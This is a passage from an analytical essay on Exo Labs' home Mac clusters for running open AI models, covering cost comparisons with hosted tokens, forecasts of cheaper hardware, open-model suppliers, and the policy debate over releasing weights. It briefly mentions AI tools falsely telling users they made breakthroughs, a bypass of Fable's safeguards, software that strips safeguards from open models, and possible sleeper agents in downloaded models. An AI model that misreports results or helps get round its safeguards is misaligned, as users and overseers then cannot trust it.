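But the cluster's output is worth more than that of a $50 model. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, a year of it is worth $1,900, which is close to what hosts charge for GLM-5.1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosts, lists $3.08 per million output tokens in *GLM 5.1*, and LLM Reference (2026) recorded $3.50 in May. At $3.08, a year of nonstop output would cost $1,940 to rent, so $40,000 would buy about 20 years of it. The result is similar for the newer GLM-5.3. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists $4.40 for an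 immediate answer and $2.20 for one within 24 hours, or about $2,800 and $1,400 a year.

The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the owner's time, all of which favor renting, and the resale value of the Macs, which favors buying. It also leaves out the cost of input tokens. An agent that reads ten tokens for each one it writes would add about $6,200 a year to the hosted bill at OpenRouter's $0.98 per million, before any discount for repeated text, although the home cluster would also need time to process that input. If running several agents at once raised the cluster's output fourfold, it would pay for itself in about five years. The calculation also excludes the value of privacy and of access that nobody can withdraw, and an owner who cares enough about those may accept a financial loss.

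Few owners would keep a cluster running nonstop. Cheema said he used his own very little and still did a lot of his work with Claude Opus and Grok. At a tenth of full use, the year's output would be worth less than $200. He also mentioned people who spend thousands of dollars a day on tokens and would like to stop paying by the token. Even at $50 per million, $1,000 buys 20 million tokens, which this cluster would need more than eleven days to generate. Most households pay a subscription, which Ackerman puts at $20 to $200 a month. A $5,000 machine costs about as much as two years of the most expensive plan or 20 years of the cheapest.

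### The $5,000 forecast

Cheema expected his advice against spending $5,000 on a home machine to go out of date soon. He thought that within 18 months, by October 2027, the same money would buy "close to frontier level performance running quite fast". He believed that better models, software and hardware could together improve performance for the price 100-fold. As an example of the gains still possible, he said his team had made the Qwen 3.5 model run 30% faster on Apple's chips by merging steps that the software had been running separately.

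Hardware prices have since risen, which weakens Cheema's case. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory and no extra storage cost $9,499 in 2025, based on prices in MacRumors' *A Maxed Out M3 Ultra Mac Studio Will Cost You $14,099* (2025). Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 during a shortage of memory chips, as MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026) reported, and brought it back in October with a newer chip. Pandey's *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (2026) gives the new price as $22,299 and notes that two machines with half the memory are cheaper. A cluster of four 512-gigabyte machines, which Cheema priced at $40,000, would now cost about $89,000. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculated that the memory upgrade costs 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025.

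Thurrott's *Apple's Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max* lists the cheapest Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip at $5,499. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, while GLM-5.1 needs almost 400 when quantized to four bits. Apple (2026) advertises up to 4.3 times faster AI performance for the new range, but a faster chip is little help if the model doesn't fit in memory. The forecast therefore depends mostly on models getting smaller without losing ability.

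To show that progress is fast enough, Cheema presented a slide with an 18-fold gain in accuracy per joule, 5.9-fold from hardware and 3.1-fold from models. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), the study he was discussing, found a 5.3-fold gain in accuracy per watt between 2023 and 2025. Its gain from models is also 3.1-fold, but its gain from hardware is only 1.7-fold. Watts measure power and joules measure energy used over time, so a chip that finishes a task sooner looks better on Cheema's measure. The two results would agree if the newer chips finished tasks about 3.4 times faster. Cheema prefers joules, which is reasonable for someone paying the electricity bill. Even the lower figure means that efficiency doubled about every ten months, compared with every 18 months during the decades when computing moved from mainframes to personal computers. However, the study also found that local chips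 would have to become 1.5 times more efficient to match those in data centers, and greater efficiency does not lower the price of the machine.

Estimates of the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability are more encouraging. Going from $40,000 and 20 tokens a second to $5,000 and 50 tokens a second requires a 20-fold improvement in performance for the price. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or 47-fold over 18 months. But the rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. The slower rate would give Cheema a sixfold improvement by his deadline. These are also mostly rental costs, which fall partly because hosts get better at batching and compete with one another.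 A Mac buyer gets neither benefit.

Smaller models help the owner directly, and they are improving quickly. In November 2026 Edge0 (2026) released a model with 145 billion weights, about 10 billion of them active at a time, that writes more than 80 tokens a second on a laptop. The company puts peak memory use at 29 gigabytes but also describes keeping 40 gigabytes of experts in main memory, so a buyer should probably allow for more than 29. It says the model rivals specific frontier cloud models on coding and reasoning. By Edge0's figures, a laptop with enough memory already exceeds the speed Cheema wanted, but Ackerman notes that most consumer laptops have only 8 or 16 gigabytes.

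Whether Cheema is right about quality depends on which frontier he meant. A $5,000 machine now looks likely to match the best models of spring 2026 by October 2027, but it probably won't match the best models of October 2027 unless the lag of up to a year that Epoch AI found on consumer hardware shrinks a great deal. If the lag stays the same, the owner will have roughly what cloud providers were selling in late 2026, which is already much better than the model Cheema showed on a table full of Macs.

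## Open models: allies, differences and the safety objection

Even a cheap cluster needs a model to run, and Exo Labs relies on other companies to release one. Many people in the industry want those releases to continue, including hobbyists, start-ups and Nvidia. Others object that once a capable model is public, nobody can withdraw it or see what people do with it. Exo Labs has said very little about this objection, though it has said a good deal about the benefits of open models.

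### Who supplies the models

exo loads its models from Hugging Face, according to the organizer's introduction to the panel of Khalil and colleagues. Apart from Google's Gemma, the open models that Cheema named at the 2026 workshop were all Chinese: GLM, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. At the summit that summer he picked out the releases that had mattered most to him. Meta's Llama 405B came first, and the others were DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and GLM 5.2, which he judged to be "Opus level". Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

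Amazon's Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron, which Exo Labs demonstrated at the summit, are American alternatives. Nvidia has an unusually dependable motive for giving models away, because each one gives people a reason to buy its chips. On the panel that Khalil and colleagues recorded, Khalil said Nvidia also publishes Nemotron's training data and recipes. Few developers do this. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none included the account of training data that the definition requires. People can run and alter such models but can't rebuild them, so they still need the developer for the next version.

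Exo Labs also has to adapt to each developer's design decisions, which can affect how soon Mac owners get to use a model even if the developer never considered Macs. Its team easily converted GLM-5.1 to Apple's format within a day of its release because GLM-5 had the same architecture. Gemma 4 took much more work because it stores its intermediate results in an unusual way.

### Hobbyists and model builders

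Many of the most committed users of local AI are hobbyists, who gather on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's models. Ahmad Osman, one of its moderators, argued in *Why Open-Source AI Is Essential for Civilizational Infrastructure* that people who can only rent intelligence from a few closed institutions lose "operational freedom", by which he means the ability to run, inspect and adapt AI without asking permission. At the summit he compared the field to the 1990s of Linux, the free operating system, which had enthusiastic users long before it was easy to install. He now runs Qwen models with 27 billion weights on the same graphics cards he used for Llama 2.

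Osman called Cheema a member of this community, but Cheema doubts some of what it produces. He told the workshop that the best sources on local hardware were Reddit and Twitter, where "everyone says different things". He liked that amateurs could now run experiments with AI tools, but said the tools also tell people they have made a breakthrough when they haven't. He compared asking an agent to make a model faster, with no hypothesis to test, to a "slot machine". He presented the company's benchmark site as a remedy for these unreliable claims.

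Arcee and Prime Intellect train models, which Exo Labs leaves to others. According to AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026), the write-up of another panel at the summit, Arcee started in 2023 by adapting other developers' open models for businesses. Its customers worried about relying on Chinese models, so the company reorganized to train its own model with 400 billion weights in six months, with help from Nvidia and Prime Intellect. That model, Trinity, is one of the few strong open models from outside China.

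Prime Intellect focuses on training existing models further for a single job. Its chief executive, Vincent Weisser, said that the finance company Ramp had spent a week or two adapting an older model, and that it then beat Anthropic's Opus at finding information in financial spreadsheets, for a fraction of the price of Haiku, Anthropic's cheap model. He gave no scores. If such results are common, they considerably strengthen Exo Labs' case, because a model that does one job well can be small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

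Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, also reported that businesses became more willing to use Chinese open models after Fable's suspension, because they could keep the weights. His account supports Cheema's argument about continued access, although Atkins sells an alternative to both Fable and the Chinese models. It also suggests that restricting an American model can lead customers to switch to Chinese ones.

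### Where Exo Labs differs from its allies

Exo Labs leaves it to other projects to build networks of strangers' computers. In 2025, Cheema suggested that Prime Intellect and Hyperbolic might be working on them. On a public network, the software has to handle machines that return falsified results or disconnect partway through a job.

Cheema is also sceptical of projects that pay people to rent out their computers. At the workshop he said no project with only this goal would work, and that quite a few had failed. An audience member brought up cryptocurrency mining, which stopped being worthwhile for many people at home as more miners joined. Cheema thought the rental projects were selling the wrong thing. Owners could instead sell tokens or finished tasks, perhaps through a cheap service that promised an answer within 24 hours and tried again if a machine dropped out. Each cluster would hold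 a whole model, so the machines would hardly need to communicate over the internet.

Cheema would return to the idea only if exo had a very large number of users, because a hundred Macs provide negligible computing power. He also liked the thought of owners donating their machines' idle time to science. Such a service would spread income and control more widely, but its customers would be sending requests to a stranger's house, so they would not have the privacy that Exo Labs offers its own users.

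Cheema is relaxed about closed models and advises people to use them while they build cheaper systems on open ones. He told the summit that developers had built many open models in the same way and that this was proving hard to stop. The practice is a form of distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. Closed developers often forbid it in their terms, but Nvidia and Arcee chose the OpenMDW license for Nemotron and Trinity to make it explicit that people may train on the outputs.

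This is sensible advice for a business, but it complicates the argument about power. Cheema wants open models to be a "competing force" against the closed companies. If open models improve partly by learning from closed ones, they depend on those companies continuing to sell access to their best models. A closed developer that stopped selling access to its strongest model would slow its open competitors.

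TechSpot reproduced a December 2024 post in which Cheema's display name on X was "Alex Cheema - e/acc". The label is short for effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that wants faster technological progress and opposes efforts to slow AI down. Cheema didn't argue for this position in his 2025 talk or at either of his 2026 appearances, and a display name is poor evidence of what someone believes. His case for local AI also doesn't depend on accelerationism, since someone who wanted AI to develop more slowly could still prefer people to own the machines it runs on.

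### How open exo is

Exo Labs, which asks others to be open, first published exo under the GPL, a license that lets anyone use and change the software but requires those who distribute a modified version to share their source code on the same terms. In its review of 2024, the company promised a "more open license" early in 2025. It asked past contributors to help coordinate the change, which needed their cooperation because programmers generally keep the copyright in code they contribute.

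The license changed later than promised. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, still listed the GPL in May 2025. By late December, Exo Labs was offering exo under the Apache license, which it still uses. This license lets a company such as Apple or Nvidia build exo into a closed product without sharing its changes with the people who wrote the original. Businesses therefore have fewer obligations, which helps Exo Labs find customers, but whether the software is "more open" depends on whether the freedom of those businesses matters more than the contributors' access to improvements. Exo is still open source by the ordinary definition, unlike most of the models it runs.

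The first version of the software is still public in an archive called ex-exo, but the current version kept the original repository's address and stars. Ecosyste.ms counted about 28,000 stars in May 2025, when the project still offered to make a cluster from "everyday devices", so more than half of today's 47,000 probably come from people interested in the earlier product.

### The campaign for open models

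Near the end of the summit panel, Joseph Nelson warned that open models might become harder to get unless people spoke up for them. Cheema then recommended RightToIntelligence.org, a website that had "just" appeared, for anyone who wanted to help in a nontechnical way. He described it as a way to advocate for open source and "maintain freedom of intelligence". He did not say who runs the site, which laws it wants or opposes, or whether Exo Labs is involved, and the company's home page doesn't mention the site. We can tell from his endorsement that he regards access to open models as a political question, but not what he thinks the rules should be.

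The larger companies have been more specific. On July 24, 2026, a group of them published a letter asking American policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the 25 signatories. A day later, Xinhua counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), Microsoft put the number above 270 by August 3. Mozilla, which signed the letter, says Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

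The signatories argued, as Cheema does, that open weights keep the benefits of AI from ending up in a few hands. Several of them are among the largest technology companies. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objected that the industry's "open" and "safe" camps are heading toward the same future, a complaint close to Whittaker's. Nvidia sells chips to both camps, and Microsoft rents out computing power for both open and closed models. Their support for open weights helps Exo Labs by making a ban less likely, but it is little evidence that open models would weaken companies like them.

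### The case against releasing weights

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases its weights, it loses control of them and can't easily trace or undo what others do with modified versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts wrote for governments, also warned that nobody can recall a released model. It added that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and can run open models where no one monitors them.

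A cloud company can correct its mistakes. When Anthropic learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, it added a new classifier for every customer at once. If the weights had been public, every existing copy would have stayed as it was. A cloud company can also notice a suspicious pattern of requests, close the account and tell the police. Nobody can do this for a model on someone's own machine, and Exo Labs can't easily fix the problem because the same lack of supervision that keeps an owner's medical records private also hides preparations for a crime.

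The danger grows as the models improve. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase. Moonshot deserves some credit for deliberately weakening its product. Leaving out knowledge is also a stronger safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because removing the refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. But the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and anyone could download it from November 4.

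There is evidence that criminals use open models. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some attackers bought their access from resellers, so it is unclear from the warning how much of the rise would have happened without open weights. The warning also doesn't offer much reassurance about the future, because the agency issued it less than three weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro became public.

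Some American politicians are more worried about where the models come from. In a November 20 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees said that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

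Running a Chinese model on one's own cluster addresses part of this concern because no requests go to China. Sleeper agents remain possible, and the owner still has to wait for the next Chinese release. The chairs also recommended building up American open models, so their objection is compatible with local AI. But it could leave Exo Labs with fewer good models to offer customers who work for the government.

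### The replies

Supporters of open weights argue that security teams need them too. According to Xinhua's summary of the July letter, attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Experts interviewed for NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also pointed to legitimate uses for models without safeguards, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

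This shows that some people need unrestricted models. A closed company can try to serve them separately, as Anthropic did by giving Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but such programs tend to favor large, well-known organizations and miss people like Cheema's friend, the penetration tester. Open weights also help attackers, so the choice between open and closed models depends on whether defenders can use the models to find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. A company with a good security team probably can, but a small hospital with old software may take months to install an existing fix.

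The signatories also said that closed models are not inherently safe, because relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that many outside researchers can find an open model's flaws. Both points have some force, but the second comes from open-source software, where users install an update after a flaw is found. An attacker has no reason to install a safer version of a model. Weights are also much harder to read than code. Atkins, who supports open models, distinguished trust from safety for this reason. He argued that a business has grounds to trust a model it can inspect and keep access to, but still has to check what the model produces.

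Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards from open models, gave NPR a blunter answer. He called AI an information tool like a search engine, which criminals will use as they use other tools, and objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. That objection is serious, and Cheema would agree with it. The search engine comparison is weaker, because a search company can record queries, remove results and respond to a court order.

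For people living under repressive governments, avoiding that kind of supervision may be worth accepting some crime. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that only open weights let activists fight authoritarianism with AI. A dissident has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. The best model a dissident can download today comes from China, so they would have to check how it handles subjects that Chinese censors care about. But a local copy on an offline machine can't send the developer information about its user, which may matter more.

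### What Exo Labs has said about misuse

Cheema did not discuss misuse in his 2025 talk, at the workshop or on the summit panel, and the company's home page has nothing about it. He came closest with the story of his friend, whom a safeguard wrongly stopped, but he has not said what should stop someone who does intend to misuse a model.

He could reasonably say that Exo Labs doesn't release weights and that a criminal doesn't need exo. Small models run on one ordinary computer, and anyone who can pay can rent processors to run a large model. Someone planning to use a model briefly and disappear is unlikely to choose a cluster of expensive Macs.

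That answer is fairly good for now, but it gets weaker if Exo Labs succeeds. Many people still use the largest open models through hosting companies, which can set rules and refuse customers even when the developer no longer can. Exo Labs wants to make these hosts unnecessary. If a $5,000 machine could run a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the price would deter few people, and no host would be there to notice misuse.

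Exo Labs could support some precautions without giving up its principles. Moonshot's filtering works on the owner's machine and reports nothing to anyone, so it protects privacy in a way monitoring can't. Exo Labs already compares models on local.ai, where it could tell buyers which developers have tested for dangerous abilities or removed them before release.
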